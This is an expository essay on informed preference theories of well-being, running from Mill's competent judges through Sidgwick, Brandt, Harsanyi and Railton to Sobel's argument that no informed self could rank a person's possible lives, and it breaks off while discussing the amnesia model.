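# Informed preference theories of welfare, Sobel's objection, and extrapolated preferences

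## Welfare as what a person would want if informed

According to informed preference theories, a family of views in moral philosophy, what is good for a person is what she would want, or would want herself to want, if she knew enough and reasoned well. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in the 1870s, and its best-known modern version is a formula that Peter Railton published in 1986. It has had a large following among philosophers and economists. It still faces a difficulty that David Sobel raised in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), where he argued that nobody can describe an informed self who would reliably rank a person's possible lives.

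Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person for its own sake. Being good for someone is different from simply being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Likewise, someone who gives money to a development charity does something morally good, but giving it may or may not have been good for her. Medicine and wages are good for her too, but only as means. A theory of welfare is about what they are means to.

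Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of welfare into three kinds, a division most philosophers still use. Hedonists think that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective list theorists think that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists think that welfare consists in getting what one wants. On the usual version, a desire is fulfilled if the wanted thing happens, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or know about it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences she likes, shows how hedonism differs from the other two. Suppose a user has always wanted to write a great novel, and the machine gives her every sensation of writing one. According to hedonism, only these sensations matter to her welfare. But she hasn't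 written the novel, so her desire is unfulfilled, and she lacks the achievement that some objective lists include.

### Water, bleach and cherry pie

The simplest desire theory is the actual-desire theory, on which a person's welfare consists in getting what she actually wants. Suppose a thirsty woman wants to drink from a glass. She thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. The actual-desire theory seems to imply, implausibly, that drinking from it would be good for her.

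A quick repair is to count only desires for things for their own sake. She does not want that liquid for its own sake; she wants water, or relief from thirst, and takes the glass to be a means. Her desire for the glass would therefore not count, but her thirst still would. But the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a case that this repair does not handle. He craves a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants to eat the pie for its own sake, and his desire does not depend on a false belief about means.

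Heathwood nevertheless defends the actual-desire theory. Eating the pie is bad, all things considered, for the person who wants it, because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. But the theory claims only that getting the pie is good for him taken by itself, and that is still true. The same reply works for the bleach, since drinking it would frustrate almost all of the woman's other desires.

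It works less well where ignorance leaves a person without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. He can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either job. His life might still go better outside. An actual-desire theorist could try counting the desires he would acquire as a cook or gardener and adding up their satisfaction over his whole life. But adding up satisfied desires creates another problem. In a case of Parfit's that Heathwood retells, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you would always have one to hand. The drug would give you thousands of satisfied desires, yet Parfit expected few people to accept the offer. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose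 objects hold some real appeal for the person, which would exclude the desires for the drug.

So the actual-desire theorist still has replies, but she needs a new one for each kind of case. Appealing to what the person would want if informed is meant to handle all the cases at once. If the woman knew what was in the glass, she would no longer want it, and if the monk knew what gardening is like, he may no longer prefer the monastery. But as Heathwood points out, even this approach relies on a guess about psychology, because a man who knew all about his allergy might still want the pie.

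### The schema and its three blanks

Informed preference theories share a common form:

> x is good for S if and only if S+, who is S improved in respects I, would have attitude A towards x.

S is the actual person, and S+ is her informed self, a hypothetical improved version of her whose preferences determine what is good for S. In the bleach case, S wants to drink from the glass, but S+ knows what is in it and does not want to, so drinking is not good for S. This is only a template, because a theorist still has to specify which improvements go into I, which attitude A is, and which of S+'s desires count. Most later disputes about these theories are about how to specify these three things.

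Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the list of improvements that turn S into S+ tends to grow. It begins with full information about x and about what bringing x about would involve. Critics reply that S+ must also know the alternatives to x and be intelligent enough to absorb the information. Descriptions are not always enough either. Which of two films a person would rather see depends on how each would affect her, and on this view she can know that only by seeing them, so S+ also needs experience. Finally, S+ must be instrumentally rational, meaning competent at choosing means to her ends. By this stage S+ has lived every life open to S. Theories that require all the relevant information, including what each possible life would be like to live, are called full information accounts.

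Some theorists require less than full information. Murphy (1999) notes that Sidgwick and Railton write of perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Bernard Williams requires only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. Fumagalli (2025) requires the least. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, he asks only for reasonably accurate information about the available options and a fair degree of consistency (someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c). He reserves the word "ideal" for the demanding versions, and he thinks the objections to those succeed.

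The facts S+ has must be non-evaluative, however many she has. If they included the fact that friendship is good for S, her wanting friendship for S would only reflect a judgment already reached by other means, and the theory would not explain why friendship is good for S.

Theorists must choose which of S+'s attitudes determines what is good for S. The natural choice, what S+ wants for herself, causes problems because S and S+ have different needs. A woman who wants to see a film tonight benefits from looking up the showing times, but her informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. S+ may also want things that would not benefit S. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, remarks that if he knew everything about caviar he might want it, but that giving it to him now, with an untrained palate, would do him no favour. Many theorists therefore hold that x is good for S if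 S+ would want S to have it or, in Railton's formula, would want S to want it. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, named such views "Ideal Advisor" views.

This small change in wording makes S+ someone with wishes about another person's life, and people can have such wishes for many reasons. Shemmer imagines a man, John, who wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often. We can learn about John's goals from this wish, but not about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if S+ wanted leisure for herself and hard work for S, we would conclude that S+'s wishes were perverse, not that hard work was good for S. Stipulating that S+ is benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for her, which is the notion the theory is meant to define.

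An informed preference theory must also say which desires count. Information does not make people selfish, so S+ will want many things that have little to do with S's welfare. In another of Parfit's cases, a man meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. The two never meet again, and years later the stranger is cured without the man knowing. Better information would not have removed the man's wish, yet it is hard to believe that the cure made his own life go better. The philosopher Mark Overvold made a related point about self-sacrifice, which must be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. If whatever an informed person most wants is thereby best for her, no act can meet all three conditions.

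The theory therefore needs to restrict which desires count. Sidgwick considered only what a man desires for himself, leaving out benevolent desires for others. Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a time only if the person exists then. This excludes the desire about the stranger, but it also excludes a fan's desire that her team win, and Heathwood finds it implausible that a victory she has longed for does her no good at all. No restriction is generally accepted.

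### Two motives that pull apart

The view has lasted despite these many unresolved questions. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, attributes its resilience to two intuitions, one motivational and the other epistemological.

The motivational intuition is that a person's good must connect with what motivates her. Railton holds that anything good for someone in itself must be something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. A supposed good that didn't attract her even then would be alien to her. Philosophers call this view internalism about welfare, and it underlies the usual complaint against objective list theories. If knowledge is on the list, the theory implies that learning something benefits a person even if she doesn't care about it at all.

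The epistemological intuition is that motives formed with knowledge are better than those formed in ignorance. People often act on this intuition, as when they ask locals which restaurants are good or tell children to try food before refusing it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds that a desire based on a false picture of its object is in a sense not a desire for that object. The woman at the table, for example, wants the glass as she imagines it.

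These intuitions support the same theory only up to a point, because concern for motivation favours relying on S's actual desires, while concern for knowledge favours relying on those of S+, who may be a very different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that if S has no desire for x now, giving her x satisfies no desire of hers, and that a theory on which she benefits anyway is an objective list theory with "a desire-based epistemology". Sobel thinks this is too strict. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, then it suits him already, and he would hardly feel alienated from a pleasure just because he had not known about it.

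Sobel seems right about ice cream, since one spoonful would reveal a liking that the person's present palate already supports. Caviar is less clear, because training the palate produces the liking. The more S has to change before S+ wants x, the weaker the claim that x fits anything in S. The conflict is therefore a matter of degree, and it gets worse as theorists add to the improvements that turn S into S+.

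### Two uses of the informed self, and two ways to describe her

People use S+'s preferences in two ways. In the constitutive use, S+'s preferring x makes x good for S. In the epistemic use, S+'s preferring x is evidence, possibly imperfect, that x is good for S, and something else may make it good.

Economists have held both views. In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He could not measure these directly, so he proposed to use people's desires as evidence of them, and to measure those desires through money. Half a century later, John Harsanyi made a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate criterion of what is good for him.

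The difference matters most when S+ gives a bad answer or none. Suppose S is choosing between two careers, and S+ has no stable preference between them. Someone who treats S+'s preferences as evidence of what is good for S can look for better evidence, but someone who treats them as constitutive must either accept that neither career is better for S or give up the theory. Accepting this may be reasonable if welfare comparisons are vague in the way "heap" is, since a theory that sharply classified every pile of sand as a heap or not would be suspect for that reason. Still, a theory of welfare that gave no answer for most choices between lives would be hard to take seriously.

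The epistemic use also has a drawback, because anyone who treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person needs a reason to think them reliable. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, in a passage that Fumagalli quotes, say that people's preferences indicate what is good for them if they seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what would do so. S+ plausibly meets the second condition better than S does, but her extra knowledge does not ensure that she meets the first.

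Theorists also differ in whether they describe S+ by idealization or by extrapolation. Idealization specifies the improved features she has, whatever process would produce them. Extrapolation starts from S as she is and changes her step by step until she becomes S+. For the orphan monk, an idealizing theorist would ask what he would choose if he knew exactly what it is like to be a monk, a cook and a gardener, without saying how he came to know it. An extrapolating theorist would have him spend a year in the kitchen and then a year in the garden before asking him to choose. After those two years, he need not be ideal in any respect. He might also have chosen differently had the garden come first, so the theorist has to defend the order of the steps as well as the result. The idealizing theorist has no order to defend, but has to show that someone could be the man he describes, since the description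 doesn't guarantee it.

Anyone who specifies goals for an AI needs to answer these questions, because a system that gives people whatever they ask for will give the woman the bleach, and what people want is difficult to specify directly, as Muehlhauser and Helm argued in 2012. They recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a proposal on which an AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew. The designers of such an AI would still have to answer the same questions.

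## Full information from Sidgwick to Railton, 1874 to 1986

The idea of an informed self began with John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill thought that some pleasures are better than others in quality, and not only longer or more intense. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he proposed consulting people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more desirable. Philosophers call these people Mill's competent judges.

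Philosophers disagree about how much of the later theory is already in Mill. Sobel traces full information accounts back to Mill's competent judges, and he states the root idea of these accounts without mentioning pleasure. On his statement, if someone fully acquainted with x and y prefers x for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then x does more for her well-being, whatever other properties x and y have. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, treats the judges as part of a hedonist theory. Mill took happiness to be pleasure and the absence of pain, and his judges compare only pleasures and pains. He relied on them even to compare quantities, because he saw no other way to tell which of two pains is sharper.

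Sumner's reading of Mill seems closer to the text. But the test can work without appealing to pleasure. Without the hedonism, Mill's appeal to judges is a rudimentary informed preference theory.

The judges are other people. Their vote could show that most people who know both opera and card games prefer opera, but a particular woman may differ from them, and a theory of welfare is about what is good for her. Henry Sidgwick replaced the judges with the person herself.

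### Sidgwick's forecast and Rawls's plan

Sidgwick discusses the desire theory in *The Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874 and which philosophers usually cite in its seventh edition of 1907. Heathwood thinks this may be the first in-depth treatment of the theory. Sidgwick starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. But people often get what they wanted and find it disappointing, so Sidgwick considers what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional too because a man running for office may know that the job consists largely of committee meetings and still have no idea how dreary he will find them.

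The forecast must also cover more than the thing itself, since something delightful may have terrible consequences or rule out something better. In Sidgwick's fuller formula, a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course of conduct open to him. S+ therefore differs from S in foresight and imagination, and the relevant attitude is present desire. A young man who cares little about his old age could foresee it in every detail and still care little, and the formula has no further condition that would change this.

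Sidgwick did not finally adopt this account of a person's good. Sumner reports that Sidgwick argued instead that ultimate good must be desirable consciousness, and that this is happiness. He defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable, so a person's attitude still determines which of her feelings are pleasures. But only feelings can be good for her.

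John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but applied it to the choice of a whole plan of life, since people seldom want just one thing. A woman may want to finish a long degree, have children young and live near her parents, and she may not be able to do all three. For Rawls, her good depends on the plan she would choose after careful reflection. She would review, in light of all the relevant facts, what carrying out each plan would be like, and then choose the one that best realized her more fundamental desires.

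Choosing a plan is different from adding up satisfied desires. Heathwood points out that a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction than another. Such a person can turn down Parfit's addictive drug simply because she does not want a life organized around it.

But the reflection starts from her fundamental desires. Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Heathwood finds it hard to see why vividly understanding the alternatives must make him give this up, as defenders of idealization may hope. The man might know exactly what a life in mathematics would be like and still prefer counting grass. A theorist can accept that counting grass is good for him. If the theorist instead assumes that idealization removes desires for things that aren't worth having, she is relying on a standard of worth that doesn't come from his desires, and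 so no longer holds a desire theory.

### Brandt's test by exposure

Whether the grass counter would change his mind is partly a psychological question, and Richard Brandt tried to treat it as one. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, though he did not mean any particular school of therapy. A person confronts her desires with relevant information by representing it to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The process may rely only on facts and logic. Brandt called a desire rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded.

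The repetition in Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is new. In the examples Loeb uses to introduce such theories, learning one fact is enough to remove a desire. A man who wants to see someone hanged loses that desire when he learns that the person is the defence attorney, not the accused. Other attitudes are harder to change. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who would already prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. He may not lack any particular fact, but Velleman says that cognitive psychotherapy may well extinguish his aversion, and he would then want the job in Los Angeles.

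Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it, not merely because one can imagine some process of deconditioning that would remove it. Adrian Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that this is no distinction, because what "would" happen is already a matter of imagined cases. That seems too quick, since whether a sugar cube would dissolve in tea is also about an imagined case, and the cube's actual structure settles it. But Brandt's distinction does make the verdict depend on each person's psychology. If the professor is obstinate enough, any number of vivid thoughts about California may leave him as appalled as before, and his aversion will count as rational.

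Brandt also limited the information to what the science of the person's own day accepts and what publicly accessible evidence supports. This limit makes sense in a theory of rationality, because it would be odd to criticize someone's desire on the basis of a fact nobody could have known.

Counting only the facts available at the time is much less attractive in a theory of welfare. Suppose that a smoker in 1850 repeatedly and vividly considered everything the science of his day had established about tobacco. None of it concerned lung cancer, so his desire to smoke might easily have survived. Perhaps the desire was rational, but it does not follow that smoking was good for him, since it was already harmful before researchers discovered the harm. If only available facts counted, what is good for a person could change merely because researchers published a new finding. A theorist who wants to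 avoid this has to count facts that nobody knows yet, and then there is no obvious place to stop short of all the relevant ones.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism, the view that the moral aim is to maximize social utility, which depends on what people prefer. He started from a principle he called preference autonomy, that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her.

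The principle creates a difficulty that older utilitarians did not have. Harsanyi thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to help people satisfy unreasonable wants as sensible ones. A hedonist can call a want irrational if its object does not produce pleasure. Harsanyi could not appeal to any such outside standard, so he looked for one within each person's preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the frame of mind best suited to choosing rationally. On Harsanyi's view, to say that someone wants a thing that is bad for her is to say that the want conflicts with her own deeper preferences.

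Harsanyi then built social utility from people's true preferences, but left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where they would survive full information. He excluded them on moral grounds, arguing that utilitarian obligations rest on general goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Excluding antisocial preferences is therefore a separate step from correcting for ignorance. Harsanyi could concede that a victim's pain would satisfy a sadist's true preference and still refuse to count that preference in the social total.

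This division of labour is useful because information does not have to make people nice. The drawback is that true preferences are hard to observe. Harsanyi proposed to estimate how much people value things from the risks they are willing to take for them, as when someone risks his life escaping a despotic government to get a university education. Such behaviour is primarily evidence of manifest preferences. Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about those, and even more so about true preferences.

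The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* that the reasoning that took Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences should have taken him further, to happiness. Ng considers it irrational, for example, to give too little weight to one's future welfare or to maximize biological fitness at the expense of welfare. Harsanyi can agree if information and careful reasoning would remove these preferences. Otherwise, Ng is judging them by a standard that Harsanyi's principle of autonomy rules out. But Harsanyi would then have to accept that a fully informed person who neglects her own old age is not mistaken about her good, which is awkward for him.

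### Railton's change from wanting to advising

All the formulas so far concern what the informed person would want for herself. This gives the wrong result when a person's ignorance is part of her situation. For example, the filmgoer needs the showing times, but informing her removes the need that the theorist was supposed to evaluate.

Looking up the times is only a means to seeing the film, but the difficulty also affects things people want for their own sake. Someone might delight in working out how the planets move, but his informed self has nothing left to work out. Conversely, in Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems, but its desire to tackle a complicated problem has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good.

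In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) changed the formula to deal with this. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his body, mind, history and circumstances and the laws that govern them. The result is A+, whose instrumental rationality is in no way defective. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The filmgoer's informed self has no use for the listings, but she would want the filmgoer to look them up. Railton made the general point in a note that A+ wants no more information, since there is none to be had, but may want to want more if he were in A's place.

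Richard Chappell, in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), describes the formula as designed to avoid the conditional fallacy, the mistake of analysing a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition when that condition would itself alter the fact. The formula also turns the informed self from a chooser into an adviser, hence Rosati's label "ideal advisor". According to Murphy, Railton uses second-order desires (desires about what to desire), while Sidgwick and Brandt do not.

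A+ has to form the wish while he still has his knowledge, and the wish has to be about a situation in which he lacks it. The wording is easy to misread as describing what A+ would want once he had taken A's place, but by then he would have lost his knowledge and would presumably want whatever A wants now.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and does not realise it. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, and knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. He might still wish that he would want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or would at least act as if he wanted them.

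That last qualification is sensible because wanting something can keep a person from getting it. An insomniac, for example, may be able to sleep only if she stops wanting to. Her informed self would want her to sleep but would not want her to want to sleep, so a formula that relied only on second-order desires would give the wrong result in her case.

#### What makes the liquids good for Lonnie

Railton holds that the clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and the drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. He compares a person's wants with the taste of sugar. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, her tongue and the surroundings, and Railton calls such underlying facts the reduction basis of the sweetness. The reduction basis of Lonnie's interest in clear liquids includes his dehydration, the effects of various drinks, his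 existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have the wish he has.

Railton offers an analogy with radioactive decay. Suppose a physicist who knew all the relevant laws and conditions would assign a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. If there is an objective probability of one in five, it explains her estimate, not the other way around.

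This places Railton between the constitutive and the epistemic uses of the informed self. The wishes of A+ do not make anything good for A, and to that extent they are evidence. But Railton picks out the relevant facts about A as those that A+ would draw on in forming his wishes, whereas the temperature a thermometer measures can be defined without mentioning thermometers. So if it is unclear what A+ would wish, it is also unclear which facts make up A's good.

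Railton also wanted facts about value to have a place in the ordinary empirical explanation of how people fare. He imagines Tad, a traveller in the same state as Lonnie, who happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Both do what they want, but Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless, because only Tad's wants match his interests. Tad need not believe that they match, so the explanation does not depend on anybody's opinion about what is good for him.

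Railton allowed that a person's interests might be unattractive. Some people may be made in such a way that they can't flourish without things others find wrong or repulsive. Like Harsanyi, he preferred to criticize such ends on moral or aesthetic grounds rather than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.

#### Whether A+ has definite wishes

Railton also saw that his description of A+ might not settle what A+ would want. He thought it would be no problem if A+ found several sets of wants equally appealing, since several lives may be equally good for A. Real indeterminacy would be more serious, and he suggested two ways to begin to answer it.

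One approach starts from the fairly definite idea people have of how someone's desires would shift if he learned one more thing. In Railton's example, Lonnie craves milk but would no longer want to act on the craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A long sequence of such changes might lead from the actual person, A, to his fully informed counterpart, A+. Railton said this extrapolation requires that the order of the changes not matter in the end, which he called "a big 'if'".

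The other relies on a link between belief and desire. People with very different desires, about careers for example, tend to have very different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If the description of A+ fixes everything he believes, it may also fix most of what he wants. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, one could work out A's interests from facts about A, without imagining A+. Nobody had such a theory in 1986, and the correlation is weaker evidence than Railton needs. Two people may come to agree about careers because they have similar temperaments, and then giving them the same facts would not be enough to make their desires alike.

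Railton compared a further complication to a problem of measurement. Giving someone all this knowledge may disturb the psychology one wanted to learn about, and A+ may be unable to set aside his own present desires when he considers A's position. Railton did not think this was enough to justify scepticism, since reflecting on one's preferences can change them too. He concluded that the theory needs an account of such interference, but he did not supply one.

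### The same facts, differently put

Two years later, Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that different representations move people differently. More information cannot remove this problem. The professor could picture the move to Los Angeles as a last walk through Harvard Yard or as a first winter without snow, or he could read a table of salaries and commuting times. All of these might be accurate, but he may want to go after a month of repeating one of them to himself and want to stay after a month of repeating another. Brandt's instruction to represent the facts vividly does not specify which representation to use, and it may favour whatever is easy to picture over things that matter as much but are hard to picture, such as a pension.

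An obvious fix is to expose the professor to every representation, but the order in which he meets them and the number of times he repeats each could affect what he ends up wanting. A stricter fix counts only the desires that survive under every representation. This removes the arbitrariness, but there may be no such desire for a choice as finely balanced as his.

The objection applies well beyond Brandt. Sidgwick's person has to imagine the consequences adequately, Rawls's has to review what each plan would be like, and Railton's A+ has "complete and vivid knowledge" of himself and his surroundings. Giving these people all the facts, rather than just the available ones, gives them more to represent but leaves open how they should represent it. Railton came close to this point when he allowed, in his remark about belief and desire, that the beliefs of A+ might be definite only "given a choice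 of language". Harsanyi's account does a little better because it requires careful reasoning. A careful reasoner will notice that an operation which ninety patients in a hundred survive is one from which ten die, and should not prefer it under one description and refuse it under the other. But careful reasoning does not settle how much weight to give an image against a column of figures.

The five accounts compare as follows. The last column gives the situation that the informed person's attitude concerns.

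| Account | Information required | Attitude | Whose situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick (1874) | Accurate foresight and adequate imagination of all consequences of every open course | Present desire on the whole | The informed person's own |
| Rawls (1971) | All relevant facts, including what each plan would be like to carry out | Decision on a plan of life | The informed person's own |
| Harsanyi (1977) | All relevant factual information | Preference after the most careful reasoning | The informed person's own |
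| Brandt (1979) | Facts available to the science of the day or from public evidence | Desire that survives repeated, vivid exposure | The person's own after exposure |
| Railton (1986) | Full and vivid knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances | Wish about what to want or seek | The actual, uninformed person's |

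## Sobel's 1994 argument that no informed self can rank our lives

One remedy for Velleman's objection is to have the person live each life herself, so that her preferences don't depend on whether it is presented in pictures or in figures. In a July 1994 paper in *Ethics*, Sobel examined both this remedy and the simpler method of describing the lives to her. He argued that neither works, and that defining a person's well-being by her fully informed preferences is "unworkable."

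### The step before the adding up

Sobel targets a part of consequentialism, the family of moral theories holding that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Consequentialists have to decide what to promote on people's behalf, and Sobel (1998) notes in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that they have almost always chosen people's well-being.

On this answer, the consequentialist first judges how good each life would be for the person living it, then combines these judgments in some morally acceptable way, such as adding them up or giving extra weight to the worst off. In *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the 1994 paper, the essayist Gwern reports that Sobel was puzzled that so much of the criticism had focused on the second step. Critics had long argued about whether small gains to many people can make up for a large loss to one. Sobel found no comparable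 debate about how to judge a single life, a step he considered at least as doubtful.

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to build a road to an isolated farming village. Before its economists can weigh some villagers' gains against others' losses, they need to know who gains and who loses. Hanna is seventeen and has never heard of a city. Without the road, she will farm her parents' land, marry a neighbour and die at eighty, still assuming that everyone lives as her village does. With the road, she will leave, cook on ships, learn five languages and work as an interpreter in a dozen countries. Both lives contain friends, boredom and some illness. On a full information account, the better life for Hanna is the one her informed self, Hanna+, would prefer or, on Railton's formula, would want Hanna to want.

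If nobody can make such judgments, the economists have nothing to add up. Sobel's argument threatens consequentialists who define a good life by informed preferences. In 1994 these included some of the most prominent, such as Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton. But an objective list theorist can compare the friendships and knowledge in Hanna's two lives without consulting Hanna+, and an actual-desire theorist does not need her either. So Gwern goes too far in inferring that average, negative and other welfarist kinds of utilitarianism all fail, with hedonism as a doubtful exception.

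### The argument in outline

Sobel argues by elimination. He considers the ways an informed self could learn about her possible lives and finds a fault in each. The reconstruction below keeps Gwern's division of the cases and fills in the reasoning between them.

1. On a full information account, the preferences of a person's informed self determine how good each of her possible lives would be for her.
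2. The account therefore works only if there could be an informed self who assesses all of these lives without error.
3. A person can assess some lives only by living them.
4. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
5. The informed self must learn about the lives in one of these ways:
   - **By description.** Someone tells her about the lives. By premise 3, she cannot assess all of them.
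   - **In series.** She lives the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones. By premise 4, her memories distort the later lives.
   - **With amnesia.** She lives each life without remembering the others, and recovers all the memories at the end. She then assesses the lives from a perspective that differs from those she had while living them.
6. So there could be no informed self of the kind that premise 2 requires, and the account fails.

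The argument depends mainly on the two claims about experience, premises 3 and 4. Neither is obvious, though both have everyday counterparts.

A person may have to see a film or try a food before she knows whether she likes it, and premise 3 extends this to some whole lives. In his 2009 paper, Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple, but no friend could convey that taste to him by describing it. In his summary, Gwern uses the word "revelations" for experiences that give a person information she could not get any other way.

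Ranking ice cream flavours helps illustrate premise 4 by contrast. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, notes that Sobel and Rosati both treat ranking flavours as simple compared with ranking lives. Someone who tastes thirty-one flavours in an afternoon remains much the same person throughout. Campbell points out that even here the order has some effect, since a flavour may do worse after mint chocolate chip than after "Lima Bean Delight", but the taster can rinse her mouth between flavours. The effects of living a life are harder to remove, because living it forms many of the standards by which a person judges other lives. The amnesia model is an attempt to remove these effects.

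### Describing the two lives to Hanna+

Suppose Hanna+ receives a complete account of both lives, down to every conversation and every change in Hanna's pulse. She learns that the harvest supper is the biggest night of the village's year and that Hanna looks forward to it for weeks. If Sobel is right, she still cannot learn from the account how the supper seems to someone who has never seen more than forty people in one place. She will have to imagine it using what she already knows, and a person who knows about cities is likely to picture a modest meal in a barn.

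Including Hanna's own ratings in the account would not help. Suppose it records that Hanna would give the supper nine out of ten. She would give this rating without knowing of any alternative, and we consult Hanna+ to correct for that kind of ignorance. Hanna+ contributes nothing if she adopts the rating unchanged, but to know how far to adjust it, she needs some grasp of what the evening was like.

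A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suspected that premise 3 repeats a fallacy about Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns a further fact when she first sees red. David Lewis held that she gains only abilities, such as the ability to imagine red. Sobel's argument doesn't depend on who is right about Mary. If a person can learn to imagine village life only by living in a village like Hanna's, then Hanna+ still can't imagine it after reading the account, and she is badly placed to assess that life even if she isn't missing any fact. Campbell's idealized person also learns about lives from the inside, and Campbell leaves open whether knowing what a life is like is a special kind of information.

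A defender of full information has a better reply. Railton gave A+ unlimited powers of imagination, and with these Hanna+ could perhaps imagine the supper exactly as Hanna would experience it. But Hanna doesn't know that cities exist, so Hanna+ would have to put everything she knows about cities out of her mind while imagining the evening and recall it afterward. This is hardly different from living through the evening with amnesia, so the defender still has to answer Sobel's objections to the amnesia model.

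### Living the lives in series

Suppose that Hanna+ lives both lives, one after the other, and remembers the first while living the second. If she travels first, she then becomes seventeen again and settles in the village, remembering fifty years of ports and languages. The supper now seems minor to her, and she has much to hide from the neighbours. She learns what village life is like for a retired interpreter, when she needed to learn what it is like for someone who has never travelled.

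If Hanna+ lives the village life first instead, she experiences it just as Hanna would, because she has no other life to remember. But when she sets out on her travels, she remembers a husband and grandchildren who will never be part of this life. She may spend her first voyage mourning them, though Hanna might have found it thrilling.

With only two lives, the second order at least gets one of them right. But a person has a vast number of possible lives, and only one of them can come first. Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. Suppose all of someone's possible lives include 1963. The news will affect her informed self as it would affect the person living the life only the first time she hears it, because in the remaining lives she has heard it before.

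The serial model can't be saved by keeping the informed self's memories but preventing them from distorting her experience. Gwern's reconstruction divides the model according to whether the informed self lives the same life as the actual person would or a different one, and this division shows why. If Hanna+'s memories affect what she thinks and feels in the village, she is living a different life from the one she was supposed to assess. If they have no effect, she might as well not have them while she lives there, and the serial model becomes the amnesia model.

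### Living the lives with amnesia

Sobel regarded the amnesia model as the most plausible way to inform someone about her possible lives, and Campbell describes what it requires. While the informed self is living a life, she is completely absorbed in it and doesn't remember any other life or being the informed self. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality and vividly recalls after waking. The informed self also needs an exceptional memory, because to compare whole lives she must recall how each moment felt at the time, regardless of what she thought of it later in that life.

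This fixes the fault in the serial model. Hanna+ now lives in the village and enjoys the supper as Hanna would, and her travels are as new to her as they would be to Hanna. The difficulty comes when her memories return. She remembers her delight at the supper, but she also remembers New Year's Eve in Lisbon and the markets of Istanbul. She remembers taking it for granted that everyone lives as her neighbours do, but she can't take it for granted now that she knows it is false. Sobel argued that suddenly recalling a life from such a different perspective may be very unlike living it. If so, remembering the life may not enable her to assess it.

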